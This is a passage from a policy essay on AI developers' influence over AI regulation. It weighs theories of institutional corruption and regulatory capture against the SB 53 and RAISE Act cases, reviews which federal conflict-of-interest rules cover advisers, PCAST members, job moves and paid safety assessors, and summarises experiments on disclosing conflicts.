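The review is good evidence against crude vote-buying but weaker evidence about influence in general, because a recorded vote comes at the end of a long process. For example, legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 before its final passage. A study of the final votes would count every member who voted yes as a supporter of AI regulation and miss the most important change to the bill. The review also predates super PACs.

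Studies of contributions are also hard to interpret because donors tend to give to politicians who already like them. If donors get more meetings, we can't tell whether the money or the existing relationship was responsible. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. A liberal campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. The people who wanted to attend were all campaign donors who lived in the member's district, but the emails described them, at random, either as local donors or only as local constituents. The member of Congress or the chief of staff was made available by 2.4% of offices told that the attendees were constituents and 12.5% of those told that they were donors.

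Because assignment was random, the difference is very likely due to the word "donors". But the percentages represent only a handful of meetings, all requested by one group about one bill, and the experiment did not measure whether members acted differently afterwards. It shows that contributions can buy access, which Roberts considered a normal part of politics and Thompson considers half of a corrupt relationship. Both sides can therefore accept the result without changing their minds.

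It's also unclear how far this result applies to AI developers. An ordinary constituent rarely gets to meet a member of Congress, so being a donor helps a lot. The head of OpenAI could probably get the same meeting without donating. The largest developers may get most of their access through their knowledge and prominence, which studies of contributions can't measure.

### What the public comments show

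Written comments on proposed federal rules are a useful comparison, because anyone can submit one and most are public. In a November 2026 study of AI-related proposals, Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence in these comments than universities and civil society groups did.

Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments. They removed attachments shorter than two pages, supplementary files and near-identical submissions from mass campaigns, which left about a fifth of them. They also kept only proposals and requests that an agency later responded to, for example with a report or guidance, to study consultations that officials took seriously.

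The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did, because an earlier study had found this among food companies commenting on public health policy. About half of the business comments contained a self-citation, but this rate was not reliably different from that of other groups. A small group of 38 commenters, 5% of the total, produced 55% of all self-citations. They were thirteen civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions, so any danger from self-produced evidence does not come mainly from industry.

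Trade associations complicate this result because, in comments of equal length, they cited legal sources about 3.3 times as often as individual businesses did, and government sources about 2.3 times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies speak from experience while their associations make the legal case. Counting only what a developer submits under its own name would therefore understate what the industry supplies.

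On this evidence, public comments look much more like participation than corruption. But Tran and colleagues measured what agencies received, not what they did with it, and many of the proposals have not yet led to a regulation. They also summarise earlier research on other federal rules, in which the first studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence, but later studies with more data found that they did. A company that does well in private meetings also has less need to include its best evidence in public comments.

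### Lessig's conditions and the RAISE Act

Lessig defines institutional corruption as systemic, strategic and legal influence that makes an institution less effective at its purpose. New York's RAISE Act is a good test of this definition because its text changed so much between its passage in June 2025 and its amendment in March 2026.

The influence was lawful, as far as anyone has shown, but it was also systemic, meaning regular and predictable. Technology companies and their trade groups lobbied against SB 1047 in 2024 and against SB 53 and the RAISE Act in 2025. New York's governor can demand amendments after a bill has passed, so they could count on a second chance to weaken the RAISE Act, and they used that chance.

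It is harder to say whether the influence was strategic, meaning that somebody used it to produce the change that occurred. The industry clearly advertised and lobbied to stop or weaken the act. But the biggest change, the replacement of most of its text with California's, came from Governor Kathy Hochul's office and, according to Lapowsky's sources, went further than the local industry group had wanted. The campaign as a whole therefore meets the condition, but nobody outside the negotiations knows whether the most important edit does.

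People can describe the legislature's purpose in ways that lead to opposite verdicts. If its purpose is to enact what elected representatives agree on after public debate, privately rewriting a bill that had already passed looks like a diversion from it. But New Yorkers elected the governor too, the state's constitution gives her a part in lawmaking, and the legislature voted for the amendments.

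We can't yet know whether the changes made the law less effective, since it doesn't take effect until January 2027. They removed annual audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, which probably makes the law weaker at preventing a catastrophe. But companies may comply more readily with rules that match California's, and the amended act has an oversight office that can make regulations, though much will depend on how it uses that power.

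Lessig also asks whether the public trusts an institution and, separately, whether it has reason to. No available evidence isolates the episode's effect on New Yorkers' trust in their legislature, but they have less reason to trust a process when the decisive negotiations are private.

Hochul raised campaign money with help from people on both sides of the bill. Under Lessig's narrower idea, dependence corruption, a governor who relies on wealthy donors is still dependent on them when they disagree with each other. This is a criticism of how New York pays for elections, and it would apply to a farm bill as well. It doesn't show that the state depends on AI developers in particular.

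So the definition's main requirement, a loss of effectiveness, remains unproven for the RAISE Act. Thompson's version is easier to satisfy, because it requires only that officials gained something and gave access under conditions that tend to subvert a legitimate procedure. Negotiating in private after a public vote, while the bill's supporters and opponents help the decision-maker raise money, comes close to that description. The main defence is that amending bills after passage is an established procedure in New York. Thompson would reply that an established procedure isn't necessarily legitimate, but critics would then have to say what a legitimate one would look like.

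### Does corruption need a culprit?

Several philosophers would reject all of this reasoning because it never identifies a guilty person. In Seumas Miller's theory, as Thompson summarises it, an act is institutional corruption only if it tends to undermine the institution's purpose or processes, or the character of someone who holds a role in it. The person responsible must also have intended or foreseen this effect, or have been able to avoid contributing to it. Miller calls damage without such a person "corrosion", as when a court system's funding shrinks over several decades until its service has declined, without anyone having noticed or being responsible.

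Maria Paola Ferretti takes a stricter position, arguing that "only individuals can be held accountable for corruption". An earlier article, *Liberal Democratic Institutions and the Damages of Political Corruption* (Ceva and Ferretti 2014), defines institutional corruption as a deviation from an entrusted role. In their later work, as Thompson reports it, Ceva and Ferretti ask whether officials are using the power of their office for an agenda they could not publicly justify by the office's mandate.

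Under this mandate test, only officials can be corrupt. A developer's lobbyist holds no public office and so has no mandate to betray, though the lobbyist may have helped an official betray one. Hochul can publicly defend the RAISE amendments on the grounds that companies should face similar rules in different states. The removal of SB 53's audits is harder to assess. The public doesn't know who asked for it or why, so we can't tell whether an official could have defended the real reason openly.

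To meet Miller's condition, it is enough that someone could have avoided contributing. Miller holds that American politicians share responsibility for a corrupt system of campaign finance if they could change it together but don't. Thompson objects that this puts an honest senator who raises money in the same category as Silvio Berlusconi, the Italian prime minister whom Miller uses as an example of abuse of power for personal gain. Miller's view also obscures why the problem persists. If only one politician gives up fundraising, that politician will probably lose to someone who hasn't.

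Mark Warren, another theorist whom Thompson discusses, defines corruption as "duplicitous exclusion", in which people profess to accept that everyone affected by a decision should have a say but secretly shut some of them out. Henshall reported in 2024 that AI companies sounded more favourable to regulation in public than in closed meetings, which partly fits this definition. But much of the influence on AI law is open. Super PACs publish their spending, and Anthropic's 2024 letter to California's legislators is public. Warren's definition would miss these cases, which is roughly Thompson's objection to it.

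The dispute about culprits affects who deserves blame more than whether something needs repair. In the AI case, it is easy to imagine a lobbyist who argued for a client, a legislator who had too few staff, and an official who asked the people who knew most, none of whom did anything shameful. Miller would call any resulting damage corrosion and Thompson would call it corruption, but both could support giving the legislator more staff. Thompson also thinks individuals who could help fix a corrupt institution are at fault if they don't try.

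### Who owes a duty to the public?

Newhouse (2014), in *Institutional Corruption*, limits the idea differently, arguing that only fiduciaries can be institutionally corrupt. A fiduciary controls a resource that belongs to another person and must use it only for that person's purposes, as a trustee does with a pension fund. Congress qualifies because its authority belongs to the public. Most companies do not qualify; a pie shop, for example, can bake for profit, for charity or for fun, or switch to making candlesticks, without wronging anyone.

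Newhouse sorts the other organisations that scholars have called corrupt into "Frauds", which mislead the people they deal with, "Fiends", which endanger the public, and "Fools", which are merely bad at what they try to do. The Fiends include banks. The business scholar Malcolm Salter had called them institutionally corrupt for playing a "rule-making game", in which they lobbied for technical exemptions from a 2010 law meant to stop insured banks from trading on their own account. Newhouse accepts that such lobbying may be harmful but denies that it corrupts the bank, because the bank never held anything in trust for the public.

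On this view, a developer that lobbied to weaken the RAISE Act may have acted wrongly, but only the legislature or governor could have been corrupted. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause would not count as corruption either, because a company may generally revise its own purpose. OpenAI's founding nonprofit is a harder case, because directors of a charity hold its assets for a stated mission and can't simply choose another.

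Newhouse places credit-rating agencies, which take fees from the companies whose products they rate, among the Frauds if they falsely advertise their ratings as independent. An AI auditor that a developer hires under the White House accord would probably be in the same position. It owes its contractual duties to the developer, even though the public relies on its work.

Newhouse's test usefully specifies whose purpose counts. A fiduciary's purpose is whatever its principal wants, and the fiduciary can't change it alone. This works well for a pension fund, where the trustee can ask the beneficiaries what they want. It works less well for a legislature, because its principal is the public, which disagrees about AI. In *Institutional Corruption*, a reply to Newhouse, P. C. Taylor values the attempt to narrow the concept but thinks it needlessly discards common intuitions about what institutional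 corruption is. The best example seems to me to be a safety auditor that softens its findings to keep a client, which people would call corrupt whether or not the auditor was a fiduciary.

### Is the idea too broad?

Néron objects that theorists of institutional corruption risk treating every institutional failure as corruption. For example, when a factory lawfully pollutes the air, its customers get cheap goods, its neighbours get sick, and the market regularly fails to do what a market is for. This seems to fit the definition of institutional corruption, but economists already call it an externality and philosophers an injustice. Néron asks what we gain by also calling it corruption.

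The same question applies to AI developers, who know more about their models than regulators do and have more money than most citizens. The election-law scholar Richard Hasen argues that Lessig's complaint about Congress is really about this kind of financial inequality. Lessig replies that a legislature could depend on the wrong people even in a much more equal society.

The choice of diagnosis matters because each one suggests a different remedy. If the problem is missing information, the government could require disclosure or hire its own experts. If it is unequal political power, public funding of campaigns would help more. If it is corruption, the natural remedy is to remove a dependence, but that may achieve little if the regulator lacks knowledge that only developers have. Néron grants that the word "corruption" can move people to act when drier terms don't, but that doesn't make the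 diagnosis more accurate.

Thompson agrees that polluting factories aren't examples of institutional corruption, and thinks a tighter definition excludes them. Under that definition, an outside influence must distort the decision-making process of an official or agent who has a responsibility to citizens or members. A regulator's reliance on an AI developer could then still count as institutional corruption, but the developer's ordinary commercial failings would not.

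Néron also objects to the assumption that institutions have fixed purposes. People argue about what a market or a university is for, and their answers change. He adds that vagueness about an institution's purpose may encourage corruption by giving people more excuses. An AI regulator that must both protect the public and promote innovation could describe almost any concession to a developer as part of its job.

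Thompson's preference for judging procedures avoids some of this difficulty, but people disagree about fair procedures too. Two other critics, Bo Rothstein and Aiysha Varraich, raise the case of a union movement that gives money to a party, which then passes laws that help unions recruit. Thompson replies that no line between legitimate and illegitimate influence already exists, so citizens and their representatives have to draw one. This is reasonable as theory, but, as Thompson acknowledges, it leaves the decision with legislators who benefit from the present arrangement.

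### What would prove capture?

A claim that developers have captured AI regulation needs more evidence than a charge of corruption does. According to Carpenter and Moss, a convincing case must include an account of the public interest that opponents could dispute with evidence, and must show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. It must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. As Tran and colleagues note, Carpenter has also argued that a rule does not establish capture just because it matches one group's wishes.

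The RAISE Act partly meets this test. Its text clearly moved towards what the industry wanted, and the industry undoubtedly intended that. It is less clear that the industry caused the change, since Hochul may have had her own reasons for preferring California's law. Meeting the test also requires an argument that the original act would have served the public better. Its supporters believe it would have, but nobody has had a chance to observe this.

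Some writers think AI rules are especially prone to capture. In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, Metcalf (2025) argues this about safety rules. *Law Proofing the Future* gives a familiar economic reason: a badly designed technology law can bring large benefits to a few established companies while spreading its costs thinly over everyone else, so those companies have much more reason to organise than the public does. The article concludes that legislators should mostly leave AI to general law, such as the law of contract, fraud and liability for harm, because the biggest companies would shape any special rules.

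This is a reason to be suspicious of AI safety laws, but the state laws don't fit the prediction very well. Large developers that wanted regulation as a barrier against smaller competitors should have supported broad, expensive duties. Instead, most of their trade groups opposed the bills, and the main duties in both states now exempt smaller companies. The industry mostly got weaker rules for itself, which Carpenter calls "corrosive" capture.

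Carpenter and Moss also distinguish capture by how much damage it does. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely different one. It is weak if the industry has made the regulation less useful but the public still gains from having it. Even if critics could prove that developers captured SB 53, the capture would probably be weak. Large developers in California must now publish their safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents, and without the law they could stop at any time.

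## Which of these AI cases would existing conflict-of-interest rules catch?

Influence can trigger the rules for public officials whether or not it amounts to corruption or capture. The existing rules clearly cover a White House adviser who owns shares in AI companies, but only partly cover company executives on an advisory council and people who move between government and a developer. They don't cover a developer's election spending, its edits to a draft law, the safety framework it writes for itself or its payments to an assessor. In each case it matters how much influence would remain if everyone complied, because a rule can work as intended and still leave most of it in place.

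### A White House adviser with investments

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto from January 2025 to March 2026. He was a special government employee, so the conflict-of-interest statute, section 208, applied to him, but he could remain a paid partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. His advice could therefore change the value of companies he partly owned.

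The White House dealt with this through sales and waivers. Sacks and Craft sold over $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks, according to a May 2025 letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). He kept some hard-to-sell stakes in private crypto companies. On 5 March 2025 the White House counsel, David Warrington, gave him a waiver for "particular matters of general applicability" in that industry, as quoted by The Lever. Sacks could therefore work on rules for the whole crypto industry, but the waiver's wording did not cover an investigation of one company he partly owned.

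The White House reasoned that Sacks's remaining crypto stakes were less than 3.8% of his investment assets, and so were "not so substantial" that they were likely to affect his integrity. But if he had $1 billion invested, 3.8% would still be $38 million. An ordinary federal employee working on an industry-wide rule may keep at most $50,000 of publicly traded shares in the affected companies without a waiver. Warren asked for the total value of Sacks's investments because the public could not check the percentage.

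In June 2025, the White House posted a second memo, on AI, which described Sacks as selling his stakes in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta (Axios, 2025). He kept many smaller ones. *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation, counted 708 technology investments in his disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His filings classed 438 of the 708 as software or hardware companies, and someone checking the filings for AI conflicts could easily overlook a company listed as software.

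There is a reasonable case for letting him keep these stakes. A government that wants advice from someone who knows the industry will often have to hire someone who has invested in it, and one small holding among hundreds would hardly sway a billionaire. But an investor who has stakes in hundreds of AI-related companies also gains when the whole sector does well, and a waiver for industry-wide policy covers the decisions that affect it.

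Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon given in advance. Sacks replied that he had sold investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars at a substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) had approved his waivers. Both comments appear in the NPR report *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (Michigan Public, 2025). For at least the crypto waiver, however, the White House had written that it consulted OGE but that the decision was "within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House itself.

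In September 2025, Warren and seven other members of Congress calculated that Sacks would have reached the 130-day limit for special government employees on 25 July if he had worked every business day. According to their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2025), Craft said Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only the days he worked as AI and crypto adviser. No exact count was public. The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, points out that these employees largely keep their own count and that there is no mechanism for removing one who exceeds the limit. Reuters reported that Sacks stepped down in March 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee.

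If Sacks had sold everything and left Craft, he could no longer have profited directly from his advice, which is what section 208 is meant to prevent. He would still have had the same friends and the same opinion of regulation. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had spent months lobbying for the executive order against state AI laws that he helped shape in December 2025. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, opposed Sacks's policies but told NPR that the conflicts weren't the main issue: "My bigger problem is his judgment." If Bannon is right, Sacks would have given much the same advice without the investments. But the investments may have shaped his judgment, and conflict-of-interest rules exist because outsiders can't tell whether they did.

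### Executives on the president's science council

When Sacks left the White House post, he became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a federal advisory committee. Trump had just appointed its members, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*). The council also included Sergey Brin, a former president of Google's parent company, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The physicist John Martinis was the only university scientist among the first 13 members. AIP, which publishes science policy news, called this a striking departure from the councils of earlier presidents.

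The council's membership became more important in October 2026, when the White House set up its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports Trump's announcement that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it. The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force and leads it with Scott Kupor, Emil Michael and the trade commission's Andrew Ferguson. Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is building a system for AI companies to report hacks and other incidents. The task force's job includes preventing "overregulation", according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), an AFP report.

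At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force agreed to ask PCAST for a report on AI risk. According to Gold, the report will cover cyberattacks, the protection of essential infrastructure, biological threats, technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

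The four leaders are government officials, so the ordinary rules cover them. Kupor, for example, came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Fortune (2025) reported that he was resigning from some of the firm's funds and from company boards to head the government's personnel office. The council that will write the report is a harder case. It will assess how well companies control their models and whether they answer for failures, and its members include Zuckerberg, whose company develops frontier models, and Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips that developers use.

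The members' ethics status is less clear than Sacks's was. If the White House appointed them as special government employees, section 208 applies to them, but only when they work on a "particular matter". A general essay on AI risk might be too broad to count as one, while a recommendation about testing rules for frontier developers probably would count. OGE's exemption for committee members would cover Zuckerberg's job at Meta if the advice affected Meta no differently from other developers. It would not cover his Meta shares, so he would need a waiver certifying that the council's need for him outweighs the conflict. If members serve instead as representatives of their industry, the conflict statutes do not apply. In February 2026, before these appointments, House members asked about the council in a letter seeking more transparency (Office of Representative Foushee, 2026).

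Divestment and recusal, the usual remedies, would not work well here. Zuckerberg can't realistically sell his stake in Meta to join an advisory council, and recusal would leave almost nobody to write the report. Twelve of the 13 members are executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), and R&D World reports that all 13 have a financial stake in AI. Two members, Ellison and Safra Catz, are from Oracle, which has an infrastructure partnership with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion over five years.

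The Federal Advisory Committee Act fits the problem better because it requires a fair balance of viewpoints across the committee. The White House said it would appoint more members to PCAST, which can have up to 24, so there is room to add independent scientists. But the balance rule only affects who else is appointed, and does not require any executive to leave the committee.

The executives' defenders can point out that the council only gives advice, that its membership is public, and that a risk report written without the companies would leave out much of what they know. These are good reasons to ask the companies for evidence, but weaker reasons to let executives write the conclusions, since an independent panel could question the same people.

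### Changing jobs

People move between AI companies and government. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, announced that he would join OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to help lead a new unit called Strategic Futures. *OpenAI Taps Trump's Former AI Adviser For New Strategy Role* (2026) describes the unit's work as shaping policy on catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, and relations between developers and the federal government.

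Section 207 restricts what a former official in this position may do, but it doesn't bar him from taking the job. Its permanent ban covers only matters involving specific parties, so it wouldn't normally stop Ball from lobbying on general AI policy. He can also advise OpenAI's lobbyists behind the scenes.

The one-year ban on lobbying a former agency is wider, but it covers only senior employees. The Department of Commerce's *Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) puts the threshold for most civilian staff at a base salary of $197,220. The department houses the federal centre that tests frontier AI models. A specialist there who earned slightly less could help draft a general testing standard, join a developer, and contact former colleagues about the standard the next week.

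The clearest example of a move the other way was cut short. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the testing centre. While Burns was still going through the hiring process, the department chose Chris Fall instead, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), an official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, so there's no sign that conflict rules were the reason.

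But those rules would have made the job awkward for someone with Burns's background. Shares in a privately held developer would fall outside the exemption for small holdings, so a director who owned any would have to sell them, get a waiver or stay out of decisions that affected the company. A director who had left a developer within the past year would also normally have to stay out of evaluations of that company's models. Because the centre tests only a few companies, having to avoid one would keep a director out of much of its work. The restrictions are strictest for people who recently worked on building the technology, and the centre needs those people most.

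Full compliance also would not remove the influence of future job prospects on officials. Section 208 applies once an official starts negotiating with a company, but not while the official is only hoping for an offer. Such hopes are realistic, since the Revolving Door Project has tracked more than 100 senior Biden administration staff who went on to AI industry companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The group acknowledges that some of them may have been pushed out of government and would have preferred to stay. A regulator who expects to need a job in the industry may avoid making enemies there, even without ever discussing a job with a company.

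Longer bans would help, but officials can also join a company long after any plausible ban has ended. Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, five years after the term ended, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). Trump's appointees in that term had agreed not to lobby for five years after leaving, but Trump ended the restriction as he left office. He later promised to stop officials from joining companies they regulate, and PolitiFact found that he had not followed up.

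### Election spending

Marc Andreessen gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposes state AI laws, according to the Revolving Door Project. He sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), and his firm has investments in OpenAI. Conflict-of-interest rules might require him to withdraw from some of the council's work because of those investments. They don't cover the donation, which he could make even if he resigned from the council.

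The rules don't cover the legislators who benefit, either. Section 208 does not apply to members of Congress, and advertisements bought by an independent group don't enrich a member personally. They help the member win re-election, which Thompson counts as institutional gain.

If recusal rules covered this benefit, a super PAC could keep its strongest opponents from voting on AI bills by buying advertisements that praise them. Limiting the rule to support the legislator had sought would prevent this, but the rule would then rarely apply, because super PACs are barred from coordinating with candidates. Neither version would cover a legislator who drops an AI bill out of fear after watching what happened to Alex Bores, since that legislator has received nothing and has no interest to disclose.

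### Edits to a draft

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration wrote a framework for overseeing frontier AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, according to Politico reporting cited by Fortune (2026). The administration announced in early August that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using them. A White House official said the administration was consulting "many more" companies than those three. Conflict-of-interest rules would treat these edits much as they would treat edits to a bill, although the framework was not a draft law.

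If an official who handled the edits owned shares in one of the companies, section 208 could require that official to withdraw. A colleague without shares could then take over and accept every edit, because the colleague's duties include listening to people who know the subject, and the companies' interest in the wording is not the colleague's own. Bribery law would apply only if someone had traded something of value for the change.

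The Federal Advisory Committee Act might apply if officials had organised the companies to give advice as a group, and could then require open meetings and public records. Companies can usually avoid this by commenting separately. Outsiders can usually compare the public comments on a formal agency rule with its final text, but they couldn't do so for this framework because both the edits and the result were secret. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats wrote to ask for details.

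The secrecy doesn't prove that the companies got what they wanted. In June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic that led the company to take down its Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic was editing rules for a government that had just forced it to withdraw its main products. It may have had a lot of influence over the text or very little, and we couldn't tell which from conflict-of-interest disclosures.

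### Frameworks and paid assessors

When a developer writes its own safety framework, no official makes the decision, so the ethics rules don't apply to anyone involved. The employee who sets a threshold for dangerous biological knowledge may own company shares worth far more than Sacks's stake in any one startup, but those shares give the employee the same interest as the employer. Although the public has an interest in a strict threshold, the employee owes the public no duty under these rules.

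If a developer voluntarily copied section 208 and let only staff without shares write the framework, those staff would still depend on the company for their salaries, and executives who own shares could still approve or reject the result. The company itself has the interest that might distort the threshold, and it can't withdraw from its own decisions.

An assessor that the developer pays is in a similar position. Even if its staff owned no shares and accepted no gifts, the firm would still want the developer to hire it again. One employee can withdraw from the work, but a colleague who takes over at the same firm depends on the same fee. To remove the interest entirely, the firm would have to give up the client or find someone else to pay for the assessment.

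The answer changes if the assessor works for the government, because federal conflict rules then cover its staff and it has no fee to lose. But public employment brings its own pressures. The federal testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026), that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That could be harmless coordination, or it could give political staff a say over test results. Conflict rules would not settle which, because an instruction from a superior isn't a financial interest.

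### The cases compared

| Case | Whom the rules bind | Secondary interest | Remedy | Influence left after full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. White House adviser with AI investments | The adviser | Shares and fund stakes | Sale, recusal or waiver | The adviser's outlook and contacts; with a waiver, the investments too |
| 2. Executives on PCAST | Members, if they serve as government employees | Shares in AI companies, and jobs there | Waiver or recusal; a more balanced council | The companies' advice to the president |
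| 3. Official who joins a developer, or the reverse | The person who moves | A job offer, or shares in a former employer | Limits on contacts; sale or temporary recusal | Advice behind the scenes, work on general rules, hopes of a future job |
| 4. Developer's election spending | No official | Help with re-election, which the rules don't count | None | Legislators' hope of support and fear of attack |
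| 5. Developer's edits to a draft | Officials who handle the edits | Usually none | None, unless an official has a separate conflict | All the edits |
| 6. Developer's own safety framework | Nobody | The company's profits | None | Control of thresholds, tests and amendments |
| 7. Assessor the developer pays | Nobody, unless the assessor acts for the government | Fees and future access | None | The developer's choice of assessor and terms |

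In the first three cases, someone with a public duty has, or may soon have, a personal stake, so an ethics officer can order a sale or reassign the work. In the last four, the stake belongs to the developer or to an assessor that depends on it, or is a politician's ordinary wish to win elections, so no official has a personal interest that would require them to step aside.

### Would stricter enforcement close the gap?

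One reply is that the rules look weak mainly because the government waives them and doesn't enforce what remains. Sacks's case gives this some support. The White House appointed him, decided whether to waive his conflicts and counted the days he worked. It issued his crypto waiver about a month after Trump fired the head of OGE. Members of Congress and employee unions have raised similar concerns outside AI, about financial conflicts among staff of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting initiative, according to the GAO, the congressional watchdog.

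Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury have proposed a remedy, the SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act. According to a press release from the Office of Senator Warren (2025), the act would have required OGE to agree to Sacks's waivers, made him withdraw from more decisions that affected his investments, and made his financial disclosure public. He would probably have had to sell much more or turn down the job. Press reports cited in Warren's May letter suggest he would have turned it down, since they said the White House had reduced the role because he didn't want to leave Craft.

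Strict enforcement would also improve PCAST. If nobody with a large stake in AI could get a waiver, the White House would have to choose other people to write the risk report, and a council of independent scientists might well reach different conclusions about how far to trust the companies. Longer cooling-off periods that covered general rules and behind-the-scenes advice would help too, because developers would gain less from hiring former officials.

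But perfect enforcement would not have changed the other four cases. Even if OGE had refused every waiver, Leading the Future could have spent the same money against Bores, the three developers could have sent the same edits, and Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause.

A defender of the reply could say that counting cases is misleading, because one adviser close to the president may matter more than a hundred lobbyists. Officials without investments might also reject edits that an investor would welcome. On this view, removing conflicts at the top would weaken the other kinds of influence too.

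Events after Sacks left the White House post give this only limited support. The export controls on Anthropic came less than three months later, which is consistent with the idea that his departure made the government tougher. But in May, technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to retreat from an order on AI, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). They did not need a conflicted adviser in that post to reach him, though Sacks still co-chaired PCAST. Inside the White House, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council has taken up the work of Sacks and his colleague Sriram Krishnan, according to Axios. Baasch had worked with them to push for a federal law overriding state AI laws.

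The state laws are better evidence because they changed without any known conflict of this kind. California's legislators dropped the audits from SB 53, and New York's governor replaced most of the RAISE Act. Public accounts of both changes describe lobbying, technical help, private negotiation and, in New York, campaign fundraising. None mentions an official who owned shares in a developer, so they show no conflict that recusal or the refusal of a waiver would have addressed.

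## How well do conflict-of-interest rules work where they have been tried?

Conflict-of-interest rules can change behaviour, but most of the measured effects are modest, and disclosure, the most common rule, has the weakest record. Much of the evidence comes from medicine. Drug companies' relationship with doctors is somewhat like AI developers' relationship with regulators, because in both cases the company knows the product best and also profits from it. Other evidence comes from laboratory experiments and from studies of lobbyists and federal employees.

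### The case for regulating circumstances

Thompson makes the best theoretical argument for conflict-of-interest rules, which is that they apply to circumstances rather than motives, so they can reach officials who sincerely believe they are just doing their jobs. Thompson adds that breaking such a rule can itself be a form of corruption, because it subverts a legitimate procedure and weakens confidence in the institution.

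Psychological research supports the premise that conflicts of interest can bias people who have good motives. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that when the best treatment is unclear, biased doctors sincerely try to identify it and settle on the one that also pays them. They rarely choose money over their patients deliberately, so they would pass any honest test of motive.

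Thompson's argument has limits, though. The rules depend on knowing which circumstances have led to corruption before. Share ownership has a long record of doing so, but we know much less about what distorts the judgment of someone who tests AI models, so a legislature would partly have to guess. Someone also has to decide how large a holding is "substantial" and which companies a decision "affects", and Thompson accepts that a legislature could justify a wide range of answers. Finally, the argument shows that the rules can apply to institutional corruption, but we would need empirical evidence to know whether they reduce it.

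### Disclosure in the laboratory

Disclosure is the one element common to nearly all conflict-of-interest policies, according to *The Limits of Transparency* by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah. It is meant to help people protect themselves, because those who know about an adviser's conflict should trust the advice less.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the disclosure of conflicts of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, using jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation gives the full design. The researchers assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Advisers examined a jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For about half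 of these conflicted advisers, a note in large bold type told the estimator how the adviser earned money.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Estimators who read the warning moved about $2.50 further from the advice than those who didn't, which didn't offset the $4 rise in the advice. Their average error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 for estimators who weren't warned.

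Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why disclosure can make advice worse. One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less obliged to restrain themselves once they have warned the audience. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate what they say because they expect the audience to discount it.

In the coin experiment, even honest advisers tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice was sometimes close to the truth by accident, and sensibly discounting it could make an estimate worse. Cain describes a second experiment that dealt with this problem by using the sale prices of four local houses, which participants could judge better. Each of the estimators among the 261 participants kept the same adviser for four rounds, so advisers had a reputation to lose. The houses had sold for about $190,000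 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to write out their conflict by hand $255,000.

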